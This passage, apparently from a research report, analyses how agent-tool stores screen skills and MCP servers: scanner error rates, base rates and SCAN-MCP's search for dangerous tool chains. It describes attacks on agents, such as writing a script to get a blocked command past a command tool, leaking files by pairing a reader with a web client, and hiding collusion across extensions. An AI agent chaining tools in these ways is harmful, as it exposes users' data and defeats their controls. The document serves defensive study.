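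Long waits have returned for at least some developers. *Add-on review pending for over 2 weeks* (2026) describes an update submitted on April 6 that was still waiting more than two weeks later, though the Chrome and Edge stores had already approved it. In *Long waiting for Review?*, a developer used to waits of about ten days suspected that AI-generated submissions had lengthened them. These are individual complaints and don't show the average wait.

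Mozilla's change moved human review to after publication, without increasing the number of reviewers or hours in the capacity formula. A growing backlog no longer delayed developers, but it meant that people ran more code that nobody had read. Ranking by risk makes this more acceptable, because the extensions reviewed last should be the least dangerous. The ranking has a weakness for agent tools, because Mozilla calculated each extension's risk separately. The file reader and the web client from the contract example could both rank low on such a scale.

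### Whether capacity is really linear

Review capacity is proportional to staff only if the time per item stays the same, and automation and experience reduce that time. The next table shows how much the 14,200 hours needed for one pass through ClawHub would cover at different speeds.

| Time per check | Skills covered one at a time | Largest store in which every pair is covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 85,130 | 413 skills |
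| 1 minute | 851,300 | 1,305 skills |
| 1 second | about 51 million | 10,107 skills |

A tenfold gain in speed covers ten times as many single skills, but it extends full coverage of pairs to a store only about 3.2 times as large, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of skills. Covering all the pairs on ClawHub in the same hours would leave about 14 milliseconds per pair. That is enough time for a program to compare two short labels, but not to run an agent with both skills and observe the result. If the store then doubled in size, even the fastest check of all its pairs would take about four times as long.

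Automation also leaves work for people when a program only flags items for them to judge. Scanners already cover nearly all of ClawHub, but Yang and colleagues found that one of them advises against installing up to 45.8% of the skills it analysed. If a person spent ten minutes on each of those, the scanner would save a little over half of the original eight reviewer-years. A program that flagged one in a thousand pairs would still leave people 3.6 million cases, or about 335 reviewer-years of work.

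Reviewers also get faster with practice. Suppose each doubling of the number of completed reviews cuts the time per review by 20%. A ten-minute review would then take about one minute after ten doublings, or about a thousand reviews. This improvement has to stop at some point, because otherwise reviewers would be spending half a second on each review by the end of ClawHub's 3.6 billion pairs. Even if it never stopped, the total time to review all pairs of n skills would grow roughly as n^1.36, which is slower than the number of pairs (n^2) but still faster than the number of skills. Once reviewers reach the minimum time needed to read the material, total time grows as n^2 again. New recruits also start out slower because they have had little practice.

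AI also strains review capacity by making submissions easier to produce. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) attributes a surge in submissions to AI development tools. It also reports that AI helps reviewers by comparing similar apps and flagging suspicious changes in updates. PyPI was receiving 700 to 800 new projects a day by April 2026, about twice its 2025 average. Updates can increase even faster. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly*, a programmer's analysis, lists one package that published 392 versions in a single day in March 2026. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about 65 hours.

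Whether single-item review can keep up therefore depends on whether AI speeds up reviewers as much as it speeds up authors. Apple's average of 1.5 days suggests that a rich company can keep up, at least for now, though Chrome's backlog suggests that one can also fall behind for several months.

As a store grows, the number of pairs to review rises much faster than the number of skills. Between early February 2026 and Yang and colleagues' crawl later that year, ClawHub grew from 5,705 skills to 85,130, about 15 times as many, while the number of pairs grew about 223-fold. If the store had hired reviewers in proportion to its listings, it could have kept spending ten minutes on each skill. The same reviewer time divided among all the pairs would have come to about 200 milliseconds per pair in February and 14 milliseconds by the time of the crawl.

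## Screening each item before it is listed

Reviewing items one at a time is the only kind of review that a growing store can do in full. Most stores for agent tools use automatic scanners for this, and a few add human reviewers. How reliable the results are depends on both the scanners' error rates and how many of the items are malicious.

### What the stores check

| Store | Automatic checks | Human checks |
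|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Two outside scanners and ClawHub's own risk analysis | After user reports or severe findings |
| skills.sh | Audits by three security companies | None announced |
| SkillsMP | None | None |
| Official MCP Registry | Ownership of the publisher's name | Limited removal of malware and spam |
| Anthropic's connector directory | Policy scan of every server | Tests of each tool, for "Verified" listings only |
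| Anthropic's plugin directory | Validation and security scan of every version | By default, a reviewer publishes each version |
| OpenAI's plugin directory | Scans of descriptions, skills and server tools | A review team judges each submission |

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes how ClawHub combines findings from NVIDIA's and Tencent's scanners with a risk analysis by its own system, ClawScan. The main question is whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent. A skill that publishes posts from a user's account may get the status "Review" and a medium risk level even if no one suspects its author of bad intent. In June, ClawHub also used the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, but its current list of checks doesn't include it. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, users can later report a listing, severe findings can put it on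 hold, and ClawHub can lift the hold if the alarm was false.

The security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk audit the listings on skills.sh. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the store hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and shows the audit results before installation. But skills.sh removes a skill entirely only if it fails all three audits. This rule protects honest authors from one scanner's mistake, but it also leaves some skills on the site that two of the three companies consider malicious.

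SkillsMP says it has not tested all its skills and advises users to read the code first. The official MCP Registry screens almost as little. Model Context Protocol tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and the registry leaves security scanning to package stores such as PyPI and to other marketplaces that copy its data. This leaves gaps, because PyPI acts on malware only after publication, and a server that runs only on its author's machines may have no package for PyPI to scan.

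Anthropic's connector directory lists remote MCP servers, which the company calls connectors. A server that passes an automatic scan is listed with a "Community" label by default. Anthropic may then select servers that look highly useful for a slower review, in which people test whether each tool works. Servers that pass get a "Verified" label, which Anthropic says does not represent a security audit. Human reviewers therefore spend most of their limited time checking whether popular connectors work.

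Some of Anthropic's criteria for connectors concern other tools. Anthropic rejects descriptions that tell Claude to call software the user did not request, or that interfere with Claude's calls to other tools. It also rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing. Under this rule, the web client in the contract example would have to become two tools, one that fetches pages and one that sends data. The fetching tool could still leak the contract in a web address, and Anthropic allows read-only tools to run without asking the user each time.

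Anthropic's other directory lists plugins, which can bundle skills and MCP servers. Anthropic scans every version, and some findings hold a version until a reviewer has read it. A reviewer publishes the versions that pass, unless Anthropic lets that plugin's updates go live automatically. Anthropic promises initial and ongoing reviews in its directory policy.

 Under its terms for developers, however, Anthropic is "not obligated to monitor" listed software, though it may test it at any time.

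OpenAI's directory serves ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires any skill scans to finish successfully before an author can submit. For a plugin with an MCP server, the author must also supply a test account, a video, five requests the plugin should handle and three it should not. These cases let reviewers observe how the plugin behaves as well as read it, though they concern what the plugin does with its own tools. OpenAI also rescans published servers daily.

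### Who gets Anthropic's malware scan

Companies also install skills that never went through a directory, such as ones employees find online. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reported that Anthropic scans add-ons for malware only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which has a 20-seat minimum. Companies on the Team plan, which is sold to groups of 2 to 150, have to read the code themselves.

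Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms this for the skills and plugins that an organisation's members upload. Novaknown's claim does not hold for all add-ons, because Anthropic scans the plugins in its public directory when authors submit them, whatever plan the user has.

In the Enterprise scan, Claude reads the uploaded files and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. A fail blocks the item unless someone with the right permission overrides it. The scan does not cover MCP servers or anything the organisation had before turning the scan on. It also does not cover organisations that use their own encryption keys, retain no data or have settings for US health-privacy law, so some of the customers with the most sensitive data go without it. *Skills for enterprise*, from Anthropic, says that skills uploaded through Anthropic's API are not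 scanned either.

Organisations can instead require an owner's approval before a member publishes a skill to colleagues. Anthropic's checklist for such reviewers includes reading every file, running scripts in an isolated environment and searching for network calls. Novaknown objects that this is a security team's job and that small companies have no security team. The objection is fair, since approval by an owner who cannot read code adds little protection.

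### Three kinds of scanner

A rule-based scanner searches a skill's files for known patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords. Each match has a severity, and the scanner blocks the skill if the matches are serious enough. It is usually fast, but it can find only what somebody has written a rule for. ClawHub's own rules and the community project skillscan-security both work this way.

Hybrid scanners add a language model to the rules. Cisco's skill-scanner gives the model the skill's contents in a single prompt and adds the model's findings to those from the rules. The model can raise a finding's severity but cannot remove the finding. In NVIDIA's skillspector, the model also reviews all the findings and discards those it cannot confirm.

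An agent-based scanner opens and searches the files itself. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gathers context, compares the code with the skill's stated purpose, and then rechecks its findings. Another community project, skill-vetter, is itself a skill, with instructions for a coding agent to review the files and reach a verdict.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a comparison of these six detectors on 1,477 skills, 886 malicious and 591 benign. Researchers had built most of the malicious skills for testing, and 243 came from public stores. The team ran the hybrid and agent-based detectors with three language models: Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. The table shows each detector with the model that gave it the best overall score.

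| Detector | Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Time per skill | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rules | Rules | 7.4% | 0% | 0.05 seconds | None |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% | 25 seconds | None |
| skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 69 seconds | $0.0004 |
| skillspector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 21 seconds | $0.16 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 110 seconds | $0.55 |
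| skill-vetter | Agent with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 78 seconds | $0.0012 |

The best detector overall was skill-vetter, which no store in the study uses. The best one in use, skill-scanner, caught slightly more malicious skills but flagged nearly three times as many harmless ones.

The 7.4% recall is for ClawHub's fixed rules alone. The study did not test ClawScan, which produces the store's final judgement and draws on the other scanners too. The absence of false alarms is also less certain than it looks, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless skills on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 591.

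Screening every skill is affordable and fast enough to keep up with new listings. Scanning 100,000 skills with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6 would cost about $116. Using GPT-5.4 instead would cost about $50,600 and raise the false-alarm rate to 30.8%, but improve recall by less than two percentage points. ClawHub was gaining 380 skills a day in February 2026, and at 78 seconds each, one copy of the scanner could check a day's additions in a little over eight hours.

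Inconsistent verdicts are a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors three times on the same skills with Qwen3.6. The overall scores barely changed, but skill-vetter changed its verdict on a third of the skills in one collection from public stores, and AI-Infra-Guard did so on 64%. If a store rescans an unchanged skill on request, its author may get a different verdict by chance. Anthropic avoids this in its Enterprise scan by saving the first result.

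Recall also depends heavily on the test. On 154 malicious skills from a benchmark the team had not used before, skill-vetter missed about 71% with Qwen3.6 and about 34% with GPT-5.4. A store should therefore treat 93.0% as a result for seven particular datasets, and expect its own figure to differ.

### Why scanners flag harmless skills

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. Nearly half of these were ordinary use of an online service. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued it, which is how such services identify their customers.

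Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as a database query. In just over half of these, the code used only local inputs such as the user's own files, and in almost all the rest the detector had misread the code or text. Another 12% concerned differences between a skill's stated scope and its behaviour, and 10% concerned text that resembled a prompt injection. One skill included an instruction not to ask permission before starting the third phase of a task, and a scanner flagged this as an attempt to evade the user's control.

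Most of the remaining findings concerned software installation or files the scanner could not fully inspect. Yang and colleagues recommend treating an unreadable file as a reason for uncertainty rather than evidence of malice. ClawHub is stricter about compiled Python files, which Tencent's scanner cannot yet read, and rejects skills that contain them. This inconveniences some honest authors, but they can see what to change and are not accused of anything.

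Better instructions remove many of these errors. The team added guidance to skill-vetter based on its past mistakes and tried it on 150 new harmless skills from one dataset. With GPT-5.4, average false alarms fell from 66 to 9, and the detector also missed fewer malicious skills. The gains were smaller with the other models, and with Qwen3.6 the detector missed slightly more malicious skills than before on the unfamiliar benchmark.

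### What a false-alarm rate of 6.3% means in a store

About 60% of the skills in the comparison were malicious. The share is far lower in a real store, so a skill flagged there is less likely to be malicious.

An earlier survey confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. At that rate, a store with 100,000 skills would have 160 malicious ones and 99,840 harmless ones. A detector with 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false positive rate would flag about 149 of the malicious skills and about 6,290 of the harmless ones, so only about one in 43 flagged skills would be malicious.

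| Base rate | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 93 | 6,294 | 1.5% |
| 0.16% | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
| 2% | 1,860 | 6,174 | 23% |
| 12% | 11,160 | 5,544 | 67% |
| 20% | 18,600 | 5,040 | 79% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the rows, because most skills are harmless in all of them. At a base rate of 20%, which a small store might reach during an attack, a user would have good reason to believe an alarm. At 0.16%, automatically blocking every flagged skill would exclude 42 harmless skills for each malicious one.

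Human reviewers could still check the skills the scanner flags. At ten minutes each, checking all 6,439 would take about 1,070 hours, or 0.6 of a reviewer-year, while reading all 100,000 skills would take more than nine reviewer-years. The scanner cuts the reading by about 94% and misses 7% of the malicious skills, as long as reviewers stay alert through dozens of false alarms for every real one.

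A real store would probably see more alarms than this. Yang and colleagues left out skills that were honest but risky, and those whose intent nobody could determine, because the detectors do not separate these categories, but a store has to screen those skills too. On ClawHub, skillspector advised against installing up to 45.8% of skills. Even if its false-alarm rate there were 22.2%, its highest in the study, about a third of ClawHub's skills would have to be malicious to produce that total.

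### Why published base rates differ so much

Surveys of skills have reported figures from about 0.1% to nearly 50%. The counts below come from Yang and colleagues, Novaknown, and *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026).

| What the survey counted | Store | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the store's own scanners | ClawHub | Whole store | 46.8% |
| Flags from the store's own scanners | skills.sh | Whole store | 23% |
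| Flags from the store's own scanners | SkillsDirectory | Whole store | 6% |
| Any vulnerability | skills.rest and SkillsMP | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Critical flaws | ClawHub and skills.sh | 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Critical flaws | skills.sh | 40,285 | 9% |
| Malicious skills, February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Confirmed malicious skills | Several public stores | 98,380 | 0.16% |

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counted. A vulnerable skill may have an honest author who handled a password carelessly, and a flagged skill may have nothing wrong with it. For example, Snyk's survey of 3,984 skills found critical flaws in 13.4% of them but confirmed only 76 malicious payloads, about one for every 52 skills.

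Estimates also depend on when and where skills are counted. The 11.9% comes from Koi Security's count of 341 malicious skills on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign. Copies can also inflate a count. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills from public stores and were left with 193. Counting copies is reasonable when estimating users' exposure, because each copy is another chance to install something harmful, but it exaggerates how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

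Reviewers can disagree about whether a skill is malicious, even after a survey has confirmed it. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills behind the 0.16% figure and upheld 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign, and the other 28 were either risky despite an honest purpose or too unclear to classify. Counting only the 95 lowers the base rate to about 0.10%. This corrects only for false positives, because the team did not recheck the other 98,223 skills for malicious ones that the first survey had missed.

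A store therefore needs its own estimate of the share of skills that are malicious before it decides how to respond when a scanner flags one. The most direct way to get this estimate is to have people read a random sample of all skills, including those that no scanner flagged. At a base rate of 0.16%, a sample of 1,000 would contain 1.6 malicious skills on average, so a precise estimate requires a larger sample.

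### Using the surrounding project as evidence

Many skills are part of a larger software project on GitHub, but most scanners ignore the rest of the project. A skill that reads cloud passwords may seem to be stealing them when examined alone, but the same behaviour makes sense in a project for managing cloud servers.

Holzbauer and colleagues used this context to recheck scanner alarms. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, then selected high-risk alarms where they could find the surrounding project. They scored how well each skill matched the project's documentation and code, and how established the project was, based on its age, activity, size and popularity. They also inspected a sample by hand. Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged skill-project pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

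That percentage is a share of the alarms the team rechecked, so it doesn't directly measure what share of all skills is malicious. It suggests that most alarms come from scanners evaluating a skill without the information that would explain it. Only flagged skills need the second check, so the work per skill remains modest.

The study could not show how many malicious skills the second check wrongly cleared, because nobody had a reliable list of which flagged skills were malicious. A convincing project is also imperfect evidence, because an attacker who took it over would inherit its good history. The same researchers found seven abandoned GitHub projects that outsiders could take over. These affected 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations. Context is therefore better used to decide which alarms a person reads first than to dismiss them automatically.

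### What single-item review cannot see

The file reader and the web client from the contract example would both pass even an error-free scanner, and they would also pass ClawHub's test of whether a skill's access fits its purpose. Anthropic warns that its Enterprise scan will not catch non-malicious skills that behave in unintended ways.

Some scanners look for dangerous combinations inside a single package. The rules in skillscan-security flag a skill that both reads secrets and contacts the network, and skill-scanner looks for suspicious combinations across a skill's files. Many legitimate skills, such as the phone-call skill, also match such rules, and the rules cannot match when the two actions are in packages by different authors. Yang and colleagues cite three papers on attacks that divide harmful behaviour among several skills.

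Even a reviewer who knew about the danger could not reach a good verdict by looking at one tool at a time, because the right answer depends on what else each user has installed. Rejecting every tool that can read private files would take useful tools away from people who install nothing that could send the files out. Approving both these tools and ones that can send files out would leave a leak possible for anyone who installs one of each.

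Anthropic's guide for enterprises partly addresses this problem. It recommends considering the combined risk when one skill uses both file-reading and network tools, and testing a new skill alongside those already in use. But the first check covers only the tools within a single skill, and the second tests whether the new skill makes the others work less well. A company could run both checks on a file-reading skill and a web skill, approve both skills, and never consider whether an agent could read a file with the first and send its contents out with the second.

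## Searching for dangerous combinations

To find out whether an agent could read a file with one approved tool and send it out with another, an administrator has to search for that path directly. SCAN-MCP, the scanner by Zha and colleagues, automates this search across tools on the same MCP server. Its published costs make it possible to work out how many tools such a search could cover.

### How SCAN-MCP finds a chain

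One server in the study has a tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool blocks any command containing certain words, such as "rm", which deletes files. An attacker can use the first tool to write a script that contains a blocked command, then use the second to run the script. This works because the command tool checks only the text it receives, which includes the script's harmless-looking name but not its contents.

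To find chains like this, SCAN-MCP first locates the code behind each tool. Developers register tools in many ways and programming languages, so SCAN-MCP uses a language model to propose which function implements each tool, and checks the proposal against the source code. It then collects that function and the functions it calls from the same project. SCAN-MCP could not match 9,654 of the 90,200 tools (10.7%) to their code and left them out.

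The model then summarises each tool with a short description, a list of what the tool takes in (such as user input or file contents), and a list of what it can affect (such as files, the network or running programs). The model has to cite code for each entry in the two lists.

Next, the program prompts the model to judge, for every ordered pair of tools on the server, whether the first could produce data that the second uses or set up a condition that the second needs. In the example, the answer is yes for the file writer followed by the command tool, because the script passes between them on disk. At this stage, the prompt includes only the tools' names and summaries, so each question is short and takes little compute. In a sample of 100 servers, about 79% of the answers were no.

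The program joins the accepted pairs into chains and applies fixed checks. The first tool must take in something an attacker could control, and the last must be able to affect the server or expose something to the network. Data must pass along at least one link. A chain may have at most four tools, with none repeated.

For each chain that passes, the model reads the tools' code and drafts an attack, with specific inputs and an effect to look for, such as a new file. SCAN-MCP counts this draft as a report. It produced 27,123 reports for the 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of those reports described chains. Some chain reports overlap, and grouping those that share a final tool and a type of fault leaves 6,848 groups. The reports in these groups are unconfirmed, and several groups could have the same underlying fault.

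### How reliable the reports are

Zha and colleagues used isolated virtual machines to try to carry out every attack that SCAN-MCP reported for the 100 sampled servers. They did the same for attacks reported by four other methods and by versions of SCAN-MCP with parts removed.

| Method | Chain reports confirmed | Single-tool reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 19 of 20 | 105 of 130 |
| SCAN-MCP without its evidence filters | 27 of 96 | 141 of 423 |
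| SCAN-MCP without the code-gathering step | No reports | 46 of 215 |
| Language model reading the raw project | 6 of 8 | 58 of 118 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | No reports | 70 of 191 |
| Semgrep | No reports | 27 of 141 |
| mcp-scanner | No reports | 0 of 2 |

The last three scanners examine tools one at a time, so they could not have reported a chain. SCAN-MCP's result of 19 out of 20 is impressive, but the sample is so small that a true rate of 75% could plausibly have produced it. The 19 chains also came from only nine servers, none with 50 or more tools. Servers that large account for 31% of the chain reports in the full collection, and nobody has tested how many of those reports are correct.

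The researchers also ran the last tool in each confirmed chain by itself, from the same starting state and with the same attacker privileges. They repeated inputs and encoded them in different ways, but none of the 19 effects appeared. This is good evidence that the earlier tools were necessary and that a reviewer testing the final tools separately would have missed these attacks.

SCAN-MCP's recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous chains on these servers, but the table gives an upper limit for the sample. Without the filters, which discard poorly supported proposals, the program found the same 19 chains and eight more. Recall with the filters was therefore at most 19 out of 27, or 70%, and lower if both versions missed any chains. Finding the extra eight took 76 additional reports, and a person had to try out each one. A company with few tools might accept that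 extra work, but a store with thousands of servers probably could not.

The other major gap is that SCAN-MCP covers only chains within one server, while nearly all the possible pairs of tools in a store are on different servers. Zha and colleagues left chains across servers to future work because servers can share data in many ways outside their own code.

### What the search costs

On a server with 22 tools, asking the model about one ordered pair of tools cost $0.00041 and took 0.44 seconds with ten threads running. The next table applies those figures to other sets of tools, on the assumption that a question about tools from different servers would cost the same. This is reasonable because the model needs only the tools' names and summaries.

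| Tools to check | Ordered pairs | Cost | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with 22 tools | 462 | $0.19 | 3.4 minutes |
| An installation with 50 tools | 2,450 | $1.00 | 18 minutes |
| One tool added to those 50 | 100 | $0.04 | 44 seconds |
| All 90,200 tools | 8.1 billion | $3.3 million | 113 years |

A large company could afford $3.3 million, and a thousand computers could finish the work in about six weeks. But the cost would keep growing, because each new tool would form 180,400 ordered pairs with those already listed, and checking them would cost about $74. If the store doubled in size, checking all its pairs from the beginning would cost about $13 million.

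Checking every set of three tools would be too expensive. The 90,200 tools form about 7 × 10^14 ordered triples, and asking the model about each would cost some $300 billion even at the price for a pair. SCAN-MCP instead builds longer chains only from pairs the model has accepted. But even if the model accepted only one in a hundred pairs across the whole store, about 73 billion chains of three tools would remain, and examining them at the study's price of $0.0015 per chain would cost about $110 million.

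The cost of examining chains also matters for a single installation. The model accepted about 21% of the pairs in the sample. If the tools in an installation of 50 were linked at random at the same rate, they would form about 58,000 chains of two to four tools, and examining them all would cost about $87. The actual cost should be lower, because the fixed checks remove chains with a harmless beginning or end, and tools from unrelated servers probably fit together less often. Stopping at three tools would cut the estimate to about $9. The $1.00 therefore covers only the first stage of an administrator's search.

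### Checking what is installed

At these costs, it makes more sense to check the tools a user has installed than every pair in the store. Checking an installation of 50 tools for dangerous pairs costs $1.00, regardless of the store's size. The result is also easier to act on, because a user or administrator can decide to do without one tool of a dangerous pair, while a store has no good reason to remove either.

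When someone adds a tool, only the pairs that include it are new. Checking 50 tools as they arrive costs the same $1.00 in total as checking them all at the end, and each warning comes while the user is still deciding whether to install the tool. Updating a tool requires rechecking only that tool's pairs. Longer chains need slightly more care, because a new tool can connect two old ones that had no link before. The checker has to save the links it has found and look for chains that pass through the new tool.

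If a million users each had 50 tools and paid for their own checks, they would spend about $1 million in total, much of it on the same popular pairs. A store could instead check each pair the first time anyone installs both tools, save the result, and reuse it until either tool changes. It would not pay to check pairs that nobody has. The store would need to know which tools people have together, though the host application could look up the saved results without sending the store a user's name.

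Researchers have tried this approach on phones. Android keeps apps separate and gives each its own permissions, but one app can sometimes use another's permissions by sending it messages. *COVERT*, by Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, describes a program meant to determine whether a set of apps is safe to install together. The program analyses each app once and produces a compact model of its permissions, the messages it sends and accepts, and the protected functions those messages can reach. A logic solver then combines the models and searches for a case in which one app can get another to do something the first has no permission to do.

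One such case involved a dictionary app and a podcast player. The dictionary had no permission to use the internet, but it could send a message that made the player open a web address. Both apps were harmless, but a malicious app in the dictionary's place could have used the player to show the user a fake payment page.

The researchers divided 500 apps into ten groups of 50 to imitate the apps on ten phones. Once the program had models of the apps, checking a group took three to 12 minutes on an ordinary computer. The researchers inspected all 30 warnings for one group by hand and found that 18 were real vulnerabilities. The 30 warnings involved only five exposed app components, each with at least one real vulnerability, so a reviewer would have had five components to examine.

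Bagheri and colleagues suggest that an organisation could use such a check on its employees' phones, since it can't repair other companies' apps but can choose which ones to allow. The administrator of a company's agents has much the same control over the agents' tools.

Smart homes provide the closest precedent for checking each new tool as it is added. In *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018) built HomeGuard, which does this for apps on Samsung's SmartThings platform. These apps contain rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an action. One app's rule might open the window when the television comes on, if the room is above 30°C. A second app might let the owner switch on the television remotely before getting home. With both installed, the window can open while the house is empty.

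HomeGuard extracts the rules from each app in advance, which takes about 1.3 seconds per app. When the owner installs a new app, HomeGuard compares its rules with those already in the home and checks whether one rule's action can set off another rule, change whether its condition holds, or work against its action. Comparing a pair of rules took at most 1.2 seconds on a 2017 phone. HomeGuard then describes any interference to the owner, who can keep the app, delete it or change its settings. It also saves the interactions the owner has accepted and uses them to search for longer chains.

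Such chains turned up among real apps. One app switched on a set of power outlets when it detected motion. A second changed the home's mode when a switch came on, and a third could unlock a door when the mode changed. Together they could unlock the door for anyone who set off the motion sensor.

Checking a particular home took less work and was more accurate. When the researchers compared 90 apps from the public collection, they did not know which devices each owner would connect and could not practically try every arrangement, so they assumed that two apps controlling the same type of device controlled the same one. In an actual home, HomeGuard reads the devices' identification numbers and can tell whether two apps control the same lamp. The risk from agent tools also depends on each user's settings. Combining a file reader with a web client is much less dangerous if the file reader can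 open only a folder of public documents than if it can open the whole disk, but a store cannot see which folder a user chose.

The method can also be applied to agents, but less precisely. A SmartThings rule does the same thing whenever its trigger and condition are met, so a solver can work out whether two rules will interfere. An agent's model chooses which tools to call, so a link between two tools means only that the agent could use them in that order. Users will also want many of those links. Someone may have installed a file reader and an email tool in order to email files, and if a checker warned about every such pair, people would soon learn to ignore it.

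### How researchers compared whole stores

Store-wide searches have succeeded where the computationally intensive work could be done once per item. In the largest, described in *Collusive Data Leak and More* (2017), Bosu, Liu and colleagues ran DIALDroid on 110,150 Android apps. The apps, 100,206 popular ones from Google Play and 9,944 known malicious ones, form about 6.1 billion pairs.

DIALDroid analysed each app separately, checking whether it put sensitive data into messages to other apps and whether it passed on data from messages it received. The analysis took an average of 3.45 minutes per app, or 6,340 hours of computing in total. DIALDroid saved the results in a database and matched outgoing messages with the apps that could accept them, which took 82 minutes. Analysing every pair of apps at 3.45 minutes each would have taken about 40,000 years.

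The matching was fast partly because only 3,372 apps, or 3% of the total, put sensitive data into outgoing messages, so the program could ignore messages from all the others. In the most serious category of dangerous pairs, the second app passed on data that it had no permission to read itself. The search found 16,712 such pairs among the Google Play apps, but the data in all of them came from just 33 apps, so correcting those 33 would have dealt with every pair in the category.

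The count of 16,712 pairs greatly overstates the danger. DIALDroid counted writing data to the phone's log or saved settings as a leak, and such cases made up about 97% of the leaks in the full collection. When Bosu and colleagues counted only data sent out through web connections or text messages, 325 pairs remained. They also read the code of ten randomly chosen pairs and found that in five, the second app was listed as accepting a type of message that it could not process. A store would have had to narrow its definition of a leak and then check the remaining pairs before acting on the results.

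DIALDroid found 91% of the leaks in a set of small test apps and raised no false alarms. COVERT found 46% of the same leaks and raised 323 false alarms. In a separate speed test on 57 real apps, DIALDroid finished in about six hours, while COVERT ran for 26 hours and then crashed. Bosu and colleagues, who ran these tests, built DIALDroid themselves, but the results still give reason to doubt that COVERT would work as smoothly on other phones as it did in its developers' tests.

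A quick first pass can also select pairs for slower analysis. In *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming*, Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017) recorded which protected data each app could reach and how it could communicate, then used simple logical rules to pick out sets of apps that might be working together. Running this filter on more than 50,000 apps led them to a large group of real apps that coordinated to increase the effect of a hidden payload. All of these apps had received the payload from the same software development kit, a package of ready-made code that developers build into their apps.

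An even simpler method worked with older Firefox extensions, which all shared one space for their code, so any extension could call another's functions. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) showed how a malicious extension could use one popular extension to download a file and another to run it, while containing no suspicious commands of its own.

In the CrossFire study, an attack is possible if the user's extensions together expose every power it needs. A program can therefore find the exposed powers by examining each extension separately, without running pairs together. CrossFire did this in about one second per extension on average, or some 35 minutes for the 2,000 most popular. SCAN-MCP's summaries could serve a similar purpose if a store reduced them to short capability labels, which a program can compare without calling a model.

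CrossFire produced 4,462 reports for the 2,000 extensions. In a random sample of 323 extensions, 255 of 351 reports (73%) were real, which suggests that the full set contained more than 3,000 exploitable weaknesses. Nine of the ten most popular extensions had at least one such weakness. A graduate student with less than a year's experience writing extensions needed about six minutes on average to turn a report into a working attack.

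The researchers then tested Mozilla's review process. They submitted an extension of about 50 lines that checked web pages for coding errors and also called NoScript, a popular extension for blocking scripts. Through that call, it could secretly connect to an address the researchers chose, which was harmless in this test. The extension passed Mozilla's automatic checks and its most thorough human review, and Mozilla approved it two days after submission. This was a single attempt, but the reviewers had the extension's complete code and had no reason to read NoScript's code alongside it.

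Buyukkayhan and colleagues did not measure how often users had the extensions an attack would need. They note that finding out would require a large survey of what people install. An agent tool store could use the same kind of information to decide which pairs to check first.

### Whether stores adopted these checks

None of these studies describes a store that regularly used its checker. Bosu and colleagues designed DIALDroid for app store owners and published both the program and its database, but report no store using it. The work in *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection* (Asăvoae and Blasco, 2016) came closer to commercial use because the researchers developed their methods with Intel Security, which sold security products but did not run a major app store.

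SmartThings could not detect interference between apps when Chi and colleagues tested it in 2018. They made their detector, HomeGuard, work without the platform's help by adding a few lines of code to each app to send the owner's settings to a separate phone app. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes several later detection systems. Its examples of conflicts include one app unlocking a door during a fire while another locks it.

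Mozilla had offered developers a toolkit that kept extensions' code apart, and Buyukkayhan and colleagues found weaknesses in only five of the 1,028 extensions in Mozilla's store that used it. But adoption was slow, and 88% of the 2,000 most popular extensions still used the older design in October 2014. Mozilla dealt with the problem in Firefox 57 by ending support for that design and requiring WebExtensions. According to *Security Analysis of Firefox WebExtensions*, by Bhavaraju, Smith and Zhang, Mozilla introduced WebExtensions partly to fix problems with the old model. Mozilla had announced the change in August 2015, before the CrossFire study appeared, so the study was probably not the cause.

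Separating the extensions removed most of the combinations a reviewer would have had to consider, and users lost little because most extensions didn't need to call one another. Agent tools are harder to separate because they already run as independent programs, and data passes between them through the model. The agent is useful because it can move data this way. Blocking it from carrying text from the file reader to the web client would prevent it from leaking the contract, but would also stop it from looking up a product named in the contract on the supplier's website.

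## Labelling tools by what they can do

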